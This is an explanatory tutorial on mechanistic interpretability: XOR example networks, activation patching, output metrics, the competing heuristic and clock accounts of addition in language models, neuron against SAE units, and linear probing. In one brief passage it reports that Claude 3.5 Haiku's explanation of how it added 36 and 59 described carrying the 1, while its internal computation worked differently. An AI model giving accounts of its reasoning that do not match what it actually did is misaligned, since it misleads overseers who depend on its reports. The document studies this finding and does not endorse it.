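# Finding out what a trained neural network computes from its internal variables

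## What is being looked for: function, algorithm and internal variables

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In almost every network in use, an optimisation procedure set the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs were right often enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Its practitioners can see every number in the network, run the network on any input and change any value midway through a run, but they lack an account of what the numbers are for.

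Interpreting a trained network's internal variables is a practice about as old as backpropagation, the method used to train it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) suggest in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that the practice arguably began with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained small networks, inspected their units and weights one by one, and compared what they found with how a person would expect the task to be done. Inspection by eye fails on networks much smaller than a language model, so researchers have had to replace it with experiments.

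### Layers, weights and activations

A network takes a list of numbers as its input and computes further lists from it, one layer after another. Each entry in a layer is the value of one unit, or neuron. To compute it, the network multiplies every value in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and bias 1. On the inputs 0.5 and 2 its sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the ReLU passes 0.5 on. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.5 and the neuron's value is 0. For a whole layer at once the rule is

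h⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ˡ⁾)

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of values in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ the table of weights leading into that layer, c⁽ˡ⁾ its biases and σ the nonlinear function. A network built only from such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and the layers between input and output are its hidden layers.

After training, the weights and biases stay the same for every input, while the values h, called activations, change with the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to that program's memory while it runs.

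Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as a vector standing for the token, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

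MLP layers in a transformer work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads running in parallel. For a given position, a head assigns a proportion to each token up to that point, averages what it extracts from their residual streams using those proportions as weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from and what information it carries are separable computations, so researchers can study one without first understanding the other.

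### One function, two algorithms

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Four lines list its behaviour completely. They do not settle how to compute it. One procedure is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

and another is

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

Each formula has its own intermediate variables. In the upper formula, they are whether at least one input is on and whether both are. In the lower one, they are whether only a is on and whether only b is on, so it can be evaluated without working out whether both are on.

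Both procedures fit into the same kind of network, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, where a unit's value is 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The OR-NAND network implements the upper formula with weights from the course chapter *Breaking Through*. One hidden unit computes OR, with weights 1 and 1 and bias −0.5. The other computes NAND, which means "not both", with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1.5. The output unit adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1.5, so it is 1 only when both hidden units are 1. The difference network implements the lower formula. One hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the other has weights −1 and 1, and both have bias −0.5. The output unit adds their values and subtracts 0.5.

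| a | b | OR unit | NAND unit | "a alone" unit | "b alone" unit | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These networks always produce the same outputs, so only their hidden activations can tell them apart. In the OR-NAND network, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same pair of hidden values, so those values don't show which of the two inputs was on. The hidden values of the difference network do show this, but they are the same for (0,0) and (1,1).

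We can also distinguish the networks with an intervention, in which we run each one on (0,0) but overwrite its first hidden unit with the value that unit takes on (1,1). In the OR-NAND network, the OR unit goes from 0 to 1 while the NAND unit stays at 1, so the output becomes 1. In the difference network, the "a alone" unit is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays 0. Anyone who had written down the OR-NAND network's formula could have predicted its output of 1 before running the experiment, even though XOR is 0 on both (0,0) and (1,1).

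With four possible inputs, the table already lists every output, so knowing the algorithm doesn't help predict them. Real networks have far too many inputs to list. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that rely more on texture than people do, and recognise an elephant by its skin where a person would use its shape. The two methods agree on ordinary photographs of elephants, so testing only on those would not show that the methods disagree on a picture with an elephant's outline and another animal's skin.

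### Where an algorithm sits in a network

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished levels of analysis that many interpretability researchers still use. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, illustrates them with sorting. The function is the mapping from an unsorted list to a sorted one. Bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort are different algorithms for computing it. The implementation, Marr's lowest level, is the physical system that carries out the algorithm. Any of these algorithms can be carried out by a laptop running Python code or by a person shuffling index cards.

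For a neural network, the lowest level has a narrower meaning. It covers which activations correspond to which variables, and researchers are mostly unconcerned with the hardware that runs the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network.

A variable's location can change without changing the function or the algorithm. If the two hidden units of the OR-NAND network are swapped, together with their weights, only the positions of OR and NAND change. The residual stream of a transformer allows many more changes of this kind. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason for a variable to occupy a single entry of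 the vector. It may lie along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many entries. This is why Olah thinks a reverse engineer has a harder task than guessing variable names. The reverse engineer must first divide the memory into variables before working out what each one means.

A claim that a network carries out an algorithm therefore requires an alignment map, a correspondence between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For each variable, the map identifies some activations and gives a rule for translating their values into the variable's values. In the OR-NAND network the translation is trivial, since an activation of 1 means true. In a trained network, the same variable might appear as activations near 0.2 for false and near 3 for true, and the map must specify the boundary between the two ranges. Méloux and colleagues require such a map to be consistent.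 Translating the activations that the network computes for a variable must give the same value as translating the earlier activations and then using the algorithm to compute the variable.

In one sense, a network's full arithmetic is already an algorithm for what it computes. Mueller and colleagues note that the complete graph of a network's computations is a correct causal account of its outputs, but is large and hard to interpret directly. Researchers want a much shorter algorithm that still tracks the internal steps, and they assume that one exists. Méloux and colleagues list this assumption among the field's premises, together with the assumption that a small part of the network carries out the computation. As support, they cite pruning experiments, in which networks keep most of their performance after losing many of their connections.

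The architecture does not determine the algorithm either. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) separates the template that an architecture follows from the particular algorithm that a trained network implements with its weights. The two XOR networks implement different algorithms even though they share an architecture and differ only in the values of their weights and biases.

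### Designed and trained networks

A designed network is one whose weights a person or program set deliberately to carry out a stated algorithm. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) opens with an example, an XOR network with one hidden unit whose output unit also receives the two inputs directly, and gives a reason for every number that matters. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 so it turns on only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output has weight −2 so that, in that case, it cancels the two inputs, which contribute +1 each. The hidden unit represents "a AND b", where a and b are the inputs, because the designers included it for that purpose.

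The designer need not be a person. Tracr, a compiler, translates programs in a small specialised language into the weights of a transformer. In 2026 language models began to write weights without a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines a network for the video game Breakout whose weights OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply. Two of its first-layer units detect the ball's direction of travel, another four compute the column where it will come down, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Astra described these features along with the weights, and two language models that later translated the weights back into code gave the same description.

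A trained network is one whose weights an optimiser set by reducing an error on data. The procedure in the 1985 report starts from an error such as

E = ½ Σ (t − o)²

where o is an output the network gave, t the output it should have given, and the sum runs over the output units. The optimiser works out how E would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E, then repeats this for example after example. Hidden units appear in the calculation only through their effect on the outputs. In the report's own words, they are units "for which there is no specified target". If a hidden unit ends up computing "a AND b", it does so because that helped to lower E, and a unit that computed something with no name in any language would have served equally well if it had lowered E as much.

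Rumelhart and colleagues reported that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", and forty years of later work have supported this often enough to make the search worthwhile. But the training procedure doesn't guarantee it. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to safety researchers, compared training with ordinary software development, in which programmers turn a design document into source code and then compile it into a binary. Training produces the equivalent of a binary directly from an objective, with no source code in between.

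A trained network has no specification, so a claim such as "this unit computes OR" is a hypothesis that only experiments on the network can support or refute. In a designed network, the same claim can be checked against the specification, and if the unit does something else, the network has a bug. Researchers studying a trained network must also choose the terms in which to describe its variables. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts points in a plane by quadrant. A neuron computing ReLU(x) seems to represent a single feature and a neuron computing ReLU(x + y) a mixture, but only because the analyst took x and y as the natural coordinates. If the axes are rotated, the same weights support the opposite reading.

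The distinction between designed and trained networks concerns where the weights came from, not how legible they are. The two kinds differ measurably inside, but a designer can hide the design, as one generator in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) does by shuffling and rescaling the units of the networks it builds. The specification still exists, so the right answer is known and designed networks remain useful for testing interpretability methods. It has not yet been established whether a method that succeeds on them will also succeed on trained networks, as Goworek and colleagues concede for the networks that language models write.

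### Two orders of search

An explanation needs both a "what" and a "where", and researchers can begin with either. In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call where-then-what, researchers first look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then try to interpret its components. They don't need a theory of the task to start, which helps if the network solves it in a way nobody would have thought of. The disadvantage is that after isolating a few dozen components, they must still work out what each one computes.

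The opposite strategy, what-then-where, starts from a candidate algorithm with named intermediate variables and searches the activations for places that behave as those variables should. Arithmetic suits this strategy because each step of a formula gives the researcher a specific quantity to look for, though it may not be present in the network. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to report the digit in position D of a number N written in base B. To calculate this digit, divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, Bᴰ is 16, the division gives about 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is 15.

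The what-then-where approach allows precise tests, but it can only find algorithms that somebody has written down, and Méloux and colleagues observe that no systematic method exists for choosing which ones to try. Even for XOR, they counted 56 formulas built from AND, OR and negation with at most three levels of nesting. Starting from the network instead of a candidate algorithm does not remove the difficulty, since they found tens of thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests in one small network trained on XOR.

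In practice researchers mix the two orders, and in both they rely on the same few operations. Darade and Thorat separate three easily confused questions: whether the network solves the task, whether it represents the quantities in the formula, and whether it uses them to produce the answer. Checking the outputs answers the first question, but the other two require work on the activations. Probing trains a small model to predict a chosen quantity from the activations, to test whether the quantity is readable there. Ablation overwrites a part's activation with an uninformative value, to test whether the behaviour needs that part. Activation patching overwrites an activation on one input with its value from another input, as in the XOR networks above, to test whether the output changes as the candidate algorithm predicts.

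## Setting up the search: the task, the inputs, the candidates and the units

Before running an experiment, researchers must decide what behaviour to explain, which inputs to compare, which algorithms to consider and which parts of the network to treat as units. Each decision limits what the experiment can find. For example, several groups studied addition in some of the same language models and reported different algorithms.

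### The task and its range

Researchers first check that the network can do the task, because otherwise there is no algorithm to find. If they train a small network themselves, they can test it on inputs held out of training. Suppose they train on 8,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A network that memorised those sums and one that learned to add will both score perfectly on them, but only the second will do well on the other 2,000. With a public language model, outsiders rarely know which sums were in the training text, so a high score shows competence but doesn't rule out memorisation. Researchers also need to compare scores with chance, because a network that guesses whether a sum is even will be right about half the time.

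Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on all 10,000 sums. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three were less accurate on larger numbers. The models did significantly better when the prompt included instructions than when it was just "a+b=", so a low score can result from a bad prompt.

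Researchers then usually discard the problems that the model gets wrong, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did in their patching experiments and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* when they searched for the parts of several models that do arithmetic. This reduces noise, but the resulting explanation covers only successes, and for GPT-J it leaves out about a fifth of the sums. Failures can be informative. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer of the arithmetic neurons they had identified to apply to the prompts it got wrong. On average more of them applied, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less.

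The range of inputs needs stating as well. Both groups used only numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens, so their results don't extend to twenty-digit sums, which a model must write in several pieces. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied three-digit addition and left sums with a carry, such as 347 + 285, out of their main experiments. They concluded that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. Handling each digit separately always gives the right answer when there are no carries, so these sums can't show what the model does when the digits interact. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on sums with carries, and report that the model uses the same mechanisms for them.

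### Pairs of inputs

Activation patching and many other experiments compare two inputs. The network runs on the base input, and the source input supplies the replacement activation. Ideally the two inputs differ in a single variable, so that any change in the output has only one possible cause.

Nikankin and colleagues paired prompts at random, for example "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =". These prompts differ in four variables: both numbers, the operation and the answer. Such pairs are good for finding every part of the network that matters, but not for determining which of the four variables a given part carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed only the first number in the prompt, which is more informative but still changes two variables, the first number and the sum.

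In the base example, 23 + 45 = 68, some part of the network may hold the first number, the second number, the sum or none of these. For each possibility, the table gives the predicted output after a perfect patch from each of three sources.

| Source | Part holds first number | Part holds second number | Part holds sum | Part holds none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 + 45 | 73 | 68 | 73 | 68 |
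| 28 + 40 | 73 | 63 | 68 | 68 |
| 31 + 46 | 76 | 69 | 77 | 68 |

With 28 + 45 as the source, an output of 73 could mean that the part holds the first number or that it holds the sum. The source 28 + 40 distinguishes those two cases, but a part that holds the sum then gives the same output as a part that holds nothing relevant. With 31 + 46, all four hypotheses predict different outputs. This source is the most informative of the three, even though it changes every variable and so breaks the rule of changing one at a time. When variables depend on one another, the researcher should choose pairs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

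Baeumel and colleagues applied this idea to digits. They kept one addend the same and changed every digit of the other, as in the base 123 + 456 = 579 and the source 123 + 562 = 685. If a group of neurons handles only the hundreds digit, copying its activations from source to base should give 679. Doing the same with a tens group should give 589, and with a units group 575. The choice of inputs can also change which circuit a search finds, even when every pair is well constructed.

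### Measuring the change in the output

After an intervention, researchers have to score what happened. The simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct answers ÷ number of inputs

The alternatives use the model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits. A token with logit z has probability eᶻ divided by the sum of eᶻ over all tokens. The logit difference compares two chosen answers,

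LD = z(r) − z(r′)

where r is the base's answer and r′ the source's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole distribution over next tokens before the intervention, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

It is zero when nothing has changed. Suppose a model computing 23 + 45 has only three possible answers: 68 (the correct answer), 73 (the source's answer) and 58.

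| | Logit of 68 | Logit of 73 | Logit of 58 | Correct? | LD (68 against 73) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 2 | 2 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Intervention A | 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | 1 | 0.28 |
| Intervention B | 6 | 2 | 8 | no | 4 | 1.99 |
| Intervention C | 6 | 8 | 2 | no | −2 | 1.99 |

Accuracy does not detect intervention A, which removes most of the model's preference for the right answer but leaves that answer on top. The logit difference does not detect B, because it compares only two answers and a third has overtaken both. KL divergence does not distinguish B from C, although only C makes the model switch to the answer the patch was meant to produce. KL can also understate changes to unlikely answers. If the logit of 73 rose from 2 to 4 and the others stayed the same, the logit difference would halve but KL would be only 0.07.

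The same name can cover different measures. What Kantamneni and Tegmark call a logit difference is the rise in one answer's logit between the unpatched and the patched run. If a patch added 3 to every logit, their measure would be 3 although no probability had changed. Nikankin and colleagues used relative changes in probability instead:

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

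Here P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching raises the probability of the source's answer from 0.01% to 1%, the formula gives an effect of about 50, even though the model would still almost never give that answer.

For a prediction as specific as 679, the clearest measure is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Baeumel and colleagues tracked all eight ways of combining the digits of the two answers. When they patched the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the predicted combination rose from 0.23% to 45.79%, and that combination became the model's answer in 68.5% of pairs. When they patched the tens group, the model gave the predicted answer in only 33% of pairs, so their account of the tens digit is weaker.

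### Candidate algorithms for addition

Schoolbook addition is the obvious candidate. For 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A trained network need not contain a variable for the carry, even though a designer might well include one.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1.

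Nikankin and colleagues proposed that models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to get most answers right. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and looked for patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others depended on whether a number was even, or on its remainder after division.

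An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers then took one rule at a time and switched off all its neurons. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. This is good evidence that the neurons matter on the problems their rules cover, but weaker evidence that the rules are the right description, because the researchers defined the types of rule after looking at the plots, a limitation they acknowledge.

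Kantamneni and Tegmark described a trigonometric method instead, and two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were ones that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They modelled the residual stream at a number's token as a fixed linear transformation of nine quantities: the number a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T works like a clock dial that makes a full turn every T steps. On the dial with T = 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°, the position of 5. This gives the last digit of 15 without carrying. On the dial with T = 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so that dial gives a number's rough size and the faster dials distinguish it from its neighbours. The linear term can separate 15 from 115, which have the same position on both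 dials. The researchers call this representation a helix because the dials and the linear term together trace out a kind of spiral.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and patched in the helix's approximation of the first number from another sum. The logit of the other sum's answer rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix also described the sum at the last token, where MLP layers 14 to 18 appeared to build it. But they could not find the step in which the model combines the angles. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

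The heuristic and clock accounts overlap. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which builds on the work of Nikankin and colleagues, sorts heuristic neurons by whether they respond to a range of values, a remainder, a digit pattern or an exact value. If a neuron responds to a particular remainder after division by 10, its response repeats every ten numbers, so one researcher could list it as a heuristic and another as part of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that periodic features play a part in addition, but called this a partial view.

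*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reconciliation. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which the model uses for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP layer cut it only to 86%. Individually, many of these neurons look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even number is added to an odd one. But they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that group's period.

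So in this model, rule-like neurons jointly carry out something like clock arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to have settled the dispute, and their detailed results come from one model. Some of the evidence fits either account. When they switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Either a broken dial or the loss of an "odd or even" heuristic would cause that.

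Periodic structure alone is weak evidence for the clock. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 both in language models' representations of numbers and in the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear classifier could do no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results are therefore stronger evidence for the clock than the peaks that led them to the helix.

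A model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics explained behaviour better than rival accounts, but noted that exact computation could coexist with them in the same model. For addition, the most defensible reading is that the two groups described much of the same mechanism at different scales. It is still unknown whether every heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued fits into a clock.

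### Choosing the units

The difference in scale came partly from the choice of units. Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons and found rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark began with directions in the residual stream and found a helix. Attention heads are a third option, well suited to studying how information moves between tokens. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of the 448 heads together had about 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20 mainly brought the two numbers to the last token, five helped output the sum, and four did some of both.

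Neurons and heads come with the architecture, whereas useful directions have to be found. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find them. It approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum from a long list of learned directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total size of the weights f, so that only a few are above zero on any input. The directions d are the SAE's features, and researchers label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. There can be many more features than neurons.

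The reason for wanting more features than neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature 1 is on, this gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU then turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values from two neurons. If features 1 and 2 are both on, each of their readings is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features are rarely on together.

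If networks do this, single neurons are the wrong units. The first neuron in the example responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean feature 2 or feature 3. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which argues for SAEs, cites a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such examples moved much of the field from neurons to learned features.

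In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, a network in which almost no neuron in the last layer had been easy to interpret. The retrained network used later improvements to the architecture but had the same size and training data, and Cammarata judged 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easily interpretable. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of cases had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata argues that most neurons that appear to mix several jobs grew from a single starting point. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

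As Cammarata says, these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), offers tests that depend less on such judgements. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a related model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though comparing against random text made the test easier. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

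*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although the prompts that activate it make it look polysemantic. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times would not count towards this figure. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

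Readable neurons don't guarantee a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

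In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, without the approximation that an SAE introduces. Neurons are therefore a sensible place to start in an MLP layer, but an algorithm's variables may still belong to groups of them. For example, none of the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found holds the angle on a dial by itself. The angle appears only when the outputs of the whole group are added together, as a direction in the residual stream.

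## Probing: which quantities can be read from the activations

A researcher who suspects that a network represents some quantity along a direction in its activations can use regression to look for that direction. The fitted model is called a probe, and fitting it does not change the network.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs the network on n inputs and records the activation vector hⱼ for each. Each input also needs a value zⱼ of the target, such as the sum of two numbers or whether adding them involves a carry. A linear probe makes the prediction

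ẑ = w·h + b

where w has one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. For a numerical target, least squares picks the w and b with the smallest total squared error. For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression turns the same expression into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and picks the w and b that make the true labels most probable.

The score has to come from inputs that played no part in the fitting. With 4,096 entries in h, the probe has enough weights to fit any target perfectly on 4,000 examples, even a list of random numbers. For categories the usual score is accuracy, and for numbers it is

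R² = 1 − Σⱼ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the target. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. Repeating the procedure at every layer and position shows where the quantity becomes readable.

A probe may score poorly only because the researcher chose the wrong target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case involving a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or white disc were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. The two targets describe the same board, but converting one into the other requires an exclusive-or with whose turn it is, which a linear probe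 can't compute.

With thousands of weights to set, researchers often add a penalty on their size. The result is ridge regression, which minimises

L(w, b) = Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + b − zⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, a large weight has to earn its place by improving the fit. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what this does to each direction separately. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are directions that don't correlate with one another in the data. The weight on a direction v is then

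w(v) = cov(v, z) / (var(v) + λ/n)

Suppose there are 100 examples and the target has variance 1. The activations' component along direction A has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. Their component along direction B has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, about what chance alone would produce in 100 examples. Least squares gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 10, so the probe points almost entirely along B. With λ = 10, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points along A.

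### Linear and non-linear probes

A probe can also be an MLP, which can find quantities that no weighted sum of activations would give, but it may compute the quantity itself. Suppose the recorded activations are the two inputs of XOR, a and b. A linear probe for XOR gets at most three of the four cases right, but an MLP probe with two hidden units gets all four, because it can learn the same computation as the OR-NAND network. Its perfect score shows only that the activations still contain both inputs. If the activations come from the hidden layer of the OR-NAND network instead, a linear probe also succeeds, because the network has already computed OR and NAND and the probe only has to combine them.

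Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, nevertheless argued for using the most powerful probe available. They took the aim of probing to be estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

which is the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the target T. Any probe gives a lower bound on this, and a better probe gives a tighter one. But by the same reasoning, activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues showed that the language model BERT's activations contain exactly as much, provided that different sentences never produce identical activations. So if the question is whether the information is present, the answer is yes for anything that can be worked out from the text. They concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy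 information is to extract.

Linear readability is a sensible measure of how easily a quantity can be read from a transformer's activations, because attention heads and the final layer read the residual stream through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a feature read through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. To see what happens without this constraint, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final linear layer with an MLP. In some runs, the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the activations formed a circle and the linear probe worked.

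Linear probes can therefore miss variables that a network uses, though some of these misses can be avoided by choosing a different target. Lee and colleagues list days of the week among the quantities that language models place on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced round a circle, a linear probe for the day's number, from 0 to 6, can't exceed an R² of about 0.66, because day 6 is next to day 0. Linear probes for the cosine and sine of the day's angle would fit perfectly. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the variable. The failure shows only that the probe's target isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

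### Controls

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. If 90% of the labels are "no", a probe that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. Researchers compare probes with this baseline and with controls that replace the labels, the network or the activations.

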